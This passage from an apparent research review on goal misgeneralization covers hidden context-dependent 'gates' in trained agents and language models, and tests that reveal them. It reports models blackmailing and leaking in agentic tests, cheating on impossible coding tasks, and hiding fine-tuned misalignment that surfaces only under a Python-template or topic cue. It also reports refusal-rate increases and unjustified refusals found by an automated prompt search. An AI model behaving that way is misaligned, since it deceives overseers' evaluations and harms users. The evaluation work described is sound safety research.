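Work at other organizations helps rule out some explanations. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, adapted the advice pipeline and ran it twice, producing about 18,000 documents each time. One run started from Claude's constitution and the other from a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. They then trained small add-ons for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The constitution add-ons made the models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, while the handbook add-ons made them worse. Since the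 same model wrote both sets in the same formats, the quality of the writing can't be the whole explanation, and the content of the responses also matters.

OpenAI tried something similar with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's training with conversations designed to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in twelve areas, including law, health and education. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and significantly worse on three.

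The researchers then trained on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. Scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, whereas the original reward had improved scores on seven, so varied situations were not enough on their own. Even a broad set of prompts contains few counterexamples if the reward does not distinguish the goal from its proxies.

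In another run, all of the special conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, it avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary model. This is some evidence against the view that training has to cover many topics. The model could have learned to be honest only about health, since topic is an easy cue to detect, but it mostly didn't. The published averages for the health-only and multi-topic versions cover different sets of tests, so we can't use them to determine whether the extra topics helped.

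Some of OpenAI's improvement came from the model refusing more often. After training on all twelve areas, it refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. But among prompts that both models answered, the model trained on all twelve areas scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

The closest replication of the advice result is *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University. They had the model Qwen 3.6-27B write its own ethical dilemmas, each a single question with no tools, and judge its own answers against a written specification. Fine-tuning on the selected answers reduced misaligned behaviour from 79.1% to 3.8% on a set of agentic tests for blackmail, leaking and murder. A simpler set of self-written prompts, with answers that reasoned over the same specification, reduced it to 11.6%, which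 means that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the details of the dilemmas.

The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one fact, such as whether someone had given permission, and that fact changed what the model should do. This is the text equivalent of copying a CoinRun level and moving only the coin. A rule that relies on the shared wording will get one of the two wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't train on unpaired dilemmas for comparison.

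The researchers did vary how many times they developed each of 935 starting scenarios into a pair. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 9.8% with one attempt per scenario, 1.1% with two, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with eight, so generating more data from the same scenarios didn't help on this test after the second attempt. That fits the earlier point that variants of one template don't count as separately designed environments, but to show it, the experiment would have needed to vary the number of starting scenarios.

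Developers can also train a model on documents about how an AI should behave, instead of on example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which targeted the honeypots. In a further experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested similar training under less favourable conditions. It found that the training generalized inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers couldn't demonstrate directly, and that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override it. Most of those results come from one simple setting with a single run per condition, so they seem to call for caution but don't refute the approach.

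### Benign data can hide a problem

In the cases so far, the developers controlled the whole dataset. Often they can't, and some examples of bad behaviour get in. This can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. A natural remedy is to add plenty of benign data. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this removes the misalignment or only confines it to certain contexts.

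They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats, and asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. With up to 90% insecure code, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, so the benign data had worked very well by this standard test.

The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to put its answer into a Python template, which resembles the insecure-code examples. With 20% insecure code in training, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90% insecure code, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% therefore made little difference to misalignment under this prompt.

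The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

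Adding the benign data afterwards was more effective. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 benign chats. With the Python template, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The rate was low, but a developer who ran only the standard test would have missed the remaining misalignment.

### How far the comparison with counterexamples goes

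Benign chats play much the same role here as the blue levels did in CoinRun. Since none of them looks like a coding task, the model can fit them by behaving well only in chats, and nothing in them discourages misbehaviour in a coding format.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because the intended goal in CoinRun earns full reward in every level. A gate can therefore earn the same reward but never more. When the training data contains insecure code, however, the model has to produce insecure code to fit those examples. The table shows how many training examples each rule fits in the two cases.

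| Rule | CoinRun, 5% blue counterexamples | Fine-tuning with 20% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour everywhere | 95% | 20% |
| Wanted behaviour everywhere | 100% | 80% |
| Switch between them on the cue | 100% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, only the gate fits all the training data. In CoinRun no reward favours the gate, so a designer can hope the agent will settle on the intended goal. But when bad examples remain in a language model's data, training pushes the model towards a gate, so removing those examples is a better first step than rearranging the benign ones.

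Another difference is that the benign examples made up 80% of the mixture, whereas a game designer might add only a few per cent of counterexamples. The misbehaviour in the tests also went well beyond insecure code, the only misbehaviour in the training examples, and a simple count of fitted examples doesn't explain why it spread.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that benign data can even create a gate. The researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on them had no visible effect. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael and never if it mentioned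 another name.

They explain this with a simple regression model. Two things always occur together in the 5,000 lists, the number task and the name, and either could be responsible for the German "trait". With no other data, training attributes it to the task, which has the larger effect on the model's input. Ordinary lists show that the task can occur without the trait, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the trait in a chat that mentions Michael, as a fraction of its full strength, is

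L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of German-influenced lists, n_c is the number of ordinary examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the ordinary examples resemble the influenced lists. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With 5,000 influenced lists and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without ordinary examples and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching ones. With the same number of ordinary examples but q = 0.01, L is 0.37.

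The experimental results match the formula on similarity. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They also disappeared in all nine settings in which the researchers deleted the names from every example. The first finding means that closely matched corrections are safe only if the cue is matched too, because a closer match makes any remaining difference stand out more clearly.

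This might also explain why training on OpenAI's health conversations affected behaviour on other topics. The other 95% of training probably contained little that rewarded dishonesty on those topics, so there was little to teach the model to be honest only about health. Nobody has tested this conjecture by adding training that does reward dishonesty on other topics.

### The same corrections under one prompt or many

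The most direct test of the two designs in fine-tuning concerns *inoculation prompting*. Developers use it when a dataset teaches a desired behaviour but most of its examples also show an undesired one. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the undesired behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will then produce that behaviour only when asked.

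A behavior tied to one instruction in training can also appear under other instructions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The trained model often identified as Hitler when a system prompt contained that instruction, and sometimes even when the prompt told it *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

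*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent unwanted behaviour with a small number of clean examples, which showed only the desired behaviour. The paper tested six combinations of model and behaviours. In one, the model was meant to learn to answer in French but not to write in capitals. In another, it was meant to learn technical terminology but not harmful financial advice. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the other 95% always had the inoculation prompt.

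The researchers then kept the training examples the same and changed only the prompts that went with the clean ones. In the first version, the clean examples also had the inoculation prompt. In the second, they all had the same standard system prompt about being a helpful assistant. In the third, they had many different prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements and instructions not to show the undesired behaviour.

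On average, the undesired behaviour appeared without a request less often in the second version than in the first, and least often in the third. The desired behaviour was about equally strong in the second and third. This is close to the comparison proposed earlier for CoinRun and the robot with the bowl, where a fixed number of corrections is either given in one context or spread across many. Here, spreading them worked better, though the margin varied. When the undesired behaviour was a poetic style, the single standard prompt did worse than inoculating everything, and the varied prompts did better than the single one.

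Again, the clean examples aren't quite counterexamples, because most of the data still required the undesired behaviour. Some dependence on the prompt was therefore unavoidable, and the developers wanted it. The experiment shows how to stop the behaviour from appearing in the wrong contexts, which is a slightly different problem from preventing that dependence from forming.

Repetition helped more than might be expected from the CoinRun calculations. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the 5% of clean examples, with varied prompts, until they filled 25% of training, unrequested bad behaviour fell to about the level they got from 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. Mislabelling examples of the undesired behaviour by putting them under the varied prompts made that behaviour much more common under those prompts, while inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm.

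Finally, they replaced up to half of the bad examples under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The undesired behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in only 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement. The other 98% of levels never required the agent to miss the coin, whereas here every remaining bad example still trained the model to misbehave under that prompt.

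## Testing whether the trained agent uses a gate

An agent with a gate can earn full reward on every training level and on new levels from the same generator, so ordinary test scores won't reveal the gate. Evaluators need *held-out combinations*, which are pairings of cue and task that never occurred in training. For example, if every training counterexample had a blue background, a level with the coin on a ledge and a green background is a held-out combination.

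### Reserving combinations before training

With targeted counterexamples, the evaluator can usually check the list of training levels to find pairings of background and coin position that were left out. Broad randomization may leave out none, because every background eventually appears with every coin position. In that case, the designer has to hold some out before training, for example by generating ordinary levels with purple backgrounds but no counterexamples with purple backgrounds.

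Reserving purple has a drawback, because purple now marks a level as ordinary. With ten equally common colours and α at 2%, the background carries only about 0.003 bits of information about D. But a gate that makes the agent run right whenever the background is purple could let it follow the proxy in almost 10% of training levels without losing any reward. If the agent fails on purple counterexamples, the reservation may have caused the failure. A pass is more informative, because the agent could have learned this gate and didn't.

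The designer could instead test an agent trained with the reservation and deploy a second agent trained without it. The deployed agent would have no extra cue to exploit, but the designer would not have tested it directly.

Both parts of a held-out combination should be familiar, or the agent may fail simply because it has never seen purple. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how a scene will change, enforces this with three checks on the individual factors. One requires every test value to lie within the range of the reference data. The benchmark also estimates how common each whole combination of action, agent state and object state is, and sets a cutoff at the 1st percentile of the reference data. A combination can fall below that cutoff even if each of its parts is common.

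### Changing one cue at a time

The evaluator copies each test level and changes only the cue, in this case the background colour. If, over repeated attempts, the agent consistently takes the coin when the background is blue but runs past it when the background is green, the colour must be responsible. The evaluator should make the same change in ordinary levels too. If the agent also starts dying in ordinary green levels, the problem may be its skill rather than its goal.

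To detect a narrower proxy, the evaluator also needs a kind of counterexample that training didn't include. In the earlier example, with 50 blue counterexamples and no round object except the coin, this could be a level with a ball nearer than the coin. The agent's success rates would then look like this, where "baseline" is how often an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident:

| What the agent learned | Ordinary level, blue or green | Blue counterexample | Green counterexample | Blue counterexample with a ball nearer than the coin |
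|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | High | High | High | High |
| Plain proxy ("go right") | High | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Gate (seeks the coin only if the background is blue) | High | High | Baseline | High |
| Narrower proxy ("go to the nearest round object") | High | High | High | Low |

A gate that switches to a stopgap instead of the intended goal would probably fail in the last column too.

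Changing one cue at a time can miss a gate that responds to any of several cues. Suppose all the counterexamples had a blue background and a wooden floor, and the agent looks for the coin if it detects either. Changing only one leaves the other in place, so the agent passes both tests. Changing all the cues at once is therefore also worthwhile. If the agent fails, the evaluator can restore them one by one to see which bring the coin-seeking back.

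For a language model, the test prompts should include cues from the fine-tuning data, like the Python template that exposed GPT-4o's remaining misalignment.

Real results will be noisier than the table, so the number of test levels matters. With 100 levels of each kind and success rates around 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 levels of each kind, the standard error is about 2 points. Making both kinds from copies of the same levels usually reduces the standard error further, because differences in difficulty between levels cancel out.

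### What counts as a low or high score

Langosco and colleagues set a baseline for accidental hits in CoinRun by measuring how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed visible coins less often than expected from this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence even on them. The researchers also counted deaths and getting stuck separately from running past the coin to the end, so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

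A later study shows why the definition of the baseline matters. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 percentage points more than their baseline, which took it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, the agent's result could look like partial success.

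That baseline was a scripted agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The script made no attempt to avoid monsters or lava, so a trained agent could beat it just by surviving longer. With so many test levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap to better survival and describe the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with a coin visible behind it. An invisible coin would have been a better baseline because it gives the coin-ignoring agent the same survival skills as the agent under test.

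The evaluator also needs to know what a good score would be. Armstrong and colleagues' method used images from the new levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, and a human picked the right one. The resulting agent went back for coins that the standard agent ignored, yet it took the coin in only 71.70% of levels. An evaluator who expected nearly 100% might have concluded that it was still following a proxy. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test mazes had no path to the cheese, so the score of agents trained only on counterexamples served as the highest an evaluator could expect.

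Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored each agent on the proxy, although they never trained agents on it. An agent that rarely reaches the cheese but nearly always reaches the corner is pursuing the corner, while one that reaches neither may just be lost. In Keys and Chests, they counted the keys each agent was carrying. A counterexample has three chests, each needing one key, so an agent holding more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

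Finally, the evaluator should check what the agent can see in its input. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that it had learned colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels erased the line in about half of the levels, but the gem in only about a fifth. So in many tests the agent couldn't see the red line, and choosing the gem didn't show that it had rejected the line.

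### Mapping every position of the goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' thresholds of 1% and 10% are based on average success rates, which can hide a group of positions where the agent always fails. Their test of a single maze can reveal such a group. They ran a trained agent for 512 steps with the cheese in each of 122 positions, and coloured each position by the agent's average return.

Training with a higher share of counterexamples or a more advanced method generally produced maps with more successful squares, though some maps still had what the researchers call blind spots.

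The pattern of failures can help diagnose what the agent learned. An agent that heads for the corner will still collect cheese along its route, so its map should show a strip of successes leading there. If the agent has learned to search near the start before going to the corner, the map should also show a patch of successes around the start. To check for a gate, the evaluator can map the same maze twice, once with the background that training paired with counterexamples and once with another background. If the agent succeeds nearly everywhere on the first map but only along the strip on the second, it probably has a gate.

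Each published map shows one agent in one wall layout, so a single failed square might be due to an awkward junction rather than the agent's reliance on a proxy. Mapping several layouts would show whether the failures stay near the same position.

Evaluators can also use test results to find cues they hadn't suspected. Mini and colleagues recorded what their maze agent did in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several features. On mazes left out of the fitting, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. An evaluator could do the same with background colour, floor type and any other recorded feature. A feature can improve the prediction even if the agent doesn't use it, so the next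 step is to change that feature alone.

### Why one training run is not enough

A number called the *seed* determines the random initial network weights and the random training levels, so two agents trained with the same design but different seeds can learn different rules. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find out how much these rules vary. They simplified the colour-and-shape maze to a 5 × 5 grid with clearly visible objects, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

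They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each in 1,000 mazes. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80% of mazes. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and a few had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem.

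The explanation seems to be the way images store colour. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line but not a red one. The reward doesn't favour either channel, and which one an agent uses depends largely on the seed. This doesn't explain why agents trained on a red line against black, where only one channel shows the line, still split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

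The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each of them 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. They measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so this one was a stable feature of that agent rather than chance, even though so many agents and tests were bound to produce some unusual results.

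If one run in 512 produces a particular rule, ten runs have only a 2% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 1,500 runs. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a design that fails a quarter of the time. Few designers can train a large system hundreds of times, so they should test the exact agent they intend to use and repeat the tests whenever they retrain it. Comparing two designs still calls for several runs of each, because a lucky seed could otherwise decide the result.

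### A robot with the colours and viewpoints swapped

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, tested a real robot arm on held-out combinations. The arm learned to point at cups and place dice from 50 demonstrations per task. In training, the camera was on the left when the instruction named a red target and on the right when it named a blue one. The test swapped the camera positions, so both colours and both viewpoints were familiar but the pairings were new.

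A standard vision-language-action model followed the instruction in 29.7% of the swapped tests, went for the colour that matched the camera in 47.2%, and did neither in the remaining 23% or so. Reporting both figures is useful because the success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot is following the camera or is just confused by the new pairing.

The researchers' own method, DILL, first trains a separate network on altered recordings to give similar descriptions of the same movement under different viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. The robot's policy then learns to predict this network's description of what will happen next, and to keep viewpoint and lighting out of its own description of the present. With DILL, the robot followed the instruction in 80.2% of the swapped tests and never chose the colour that matched the camera. A version that didn't predict the future did about as well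 on this test.

Kim and colleagues also ran the simulated camera test from Xing and colleagues' study, in which each group of tasks had its own range of viewpoints. They added a test from a new viewpoint midway between the two ranges, which didn't indicate either group of tasks.

| Policy | Training pairings | Midway viewpoint | Swapped pairings | Shortcut score (swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
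| Standard, with extra training on altered recordings | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

The midway test shows that the standard policy had trouble with any new viewpoint. Its shortcut score shows that when the pairings were swapped, it usually carried out a task from the wrong group. Extra training on altered recordings hardly changed this, probably because the demonstrations of the test tasks still tied each task to a viewpoint.

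### A readable cue may not be a used one

Kim and colleagues also used *linear probes*, linear classifiers that do the same job as the probes used on the robot hand. They used them to identify the viewpoint, lighting or sensor noise from the signals that each policy uses to choose its movements. The probes were right 64.4% of the time for the standard policy and 25.4% for DILL, compared with 21.7% for guessing.

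A network can represent a cue without letting it affect the choice of goal, so a successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses a gate. Even without a gate, a robot has good reason to represent the viewpoint, because it has to translate positions in the picture into arm movements. An unsuccessful probe doesn't rule out a gate either, since the network might store the cue in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The swapped tests are much better evidence than the probe that DILL removed the shortcut.

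To test whether a network uses a piece of information, the evaluator has to change that information inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in their maze agent that seemed to track the cheese. In 200 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place replacements are an important control because replacing activity can disturb a network whatever the activity represents.

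The same method could check for a gate. The evaluator would run the agent on two copies of one counterexample, one with a blue background and one with a green background. They would then find the activity that represents the background and copy it from the blue run into the green one. If the agent then goes for the coin instead of running right, it uses the background to choose its goal.

### Searching for cues automatically

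A language model's prompt has far more possible cues than a platform game, and nobody can test them all by hand. Murray and colleagues built SURF to search for combinations that trigger a behaviour in the wrong place. It needs no access to the model's internals. The evaluator first describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right, and supplies a list of *attributes*, short descriptions of prompts like "is in Russian" or "uses formal vocabulary". SURF then repeats these steps:

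1. Draw up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts. In the first round, all attributes are equally likely.
2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits each set of attributes, and collect the tested model's answers.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the failure. Scores above 70 mean a clear failure.
4. Add the new prompts to a store and keep only the highest-scoring ones.
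5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the stored prompts that used it, and use these weights for the next draw.

For example, an attribute in three stored prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240, so SURF draws it nearly three times as often as an attribute that appears in only one prompt, with a score of 90. A search usually lasts about 20 rounds, and the researchers ran around 15 searches in parallel because each tends to settle on a different group of attributes.

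The researchers kept the top 75 results for each model and behaviour. When SURF looked for unjustified refusals, all 75 were real failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% were for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how easily the search found failures, not how often the models refuse in ordinary use, since a full search can try about 100,000 prompts to find its top 75.

The failures largely persisted when the prompts were reworded. The researchers rephrased 45 of the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. In most searches, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording.

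SURF finds prompts that trigger bad behavior, but each prompt contains many features, so the evaluator still has to change one at a time to find which ones matter. In a separate test, Murray and colleagues took 1,500 logic questions and added headings like those in Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, without changing the questions or asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed, so it's unlikely that the headings simply made the questions harder.

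The search can only combine attributes on its list, which came from Tülu 3's training prompts. It also covers only single questions and answers, so it would miss a gate that depends on something earlier in a conversation.

### Cues that nobody varied

Passing a test for one cue is weak evidence that an agent would pass a test for another. DILL's success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks was 81.6%. It fell to between 68% and 70% when the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise changed, and to 2.9% when the instructions changed. Kim and colleagues list several other cues that their method doesn't address, including the arrangement of objects and the demonstrator's habits.

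Random testing offers some protection against cues that nobody has identified. If an evaluator draws 1,000 counterexamples from a generator that varies everything it can, and the agent takes the coin in every one, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the agent fails on less than about 0.3% of the counterexamples from that generator, whatever cue a gate might use. Brown and Young tested each of their agents in more than 250 kinds of unfamiliar environment, a much broader test than a single altered level.

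But even many tests can't show whether an agent's behavior depends on a feature that has the same value in all of them. If every test level has daylight, an agent that seeks coins by day and runs to the right at night will pass. Test builders often overlook the same features as the people who built the training environments. For example, anyone testing Shah and colleagues' imagined AI scheduler in 2019 would probably have left out a pandemic, just as its training did.
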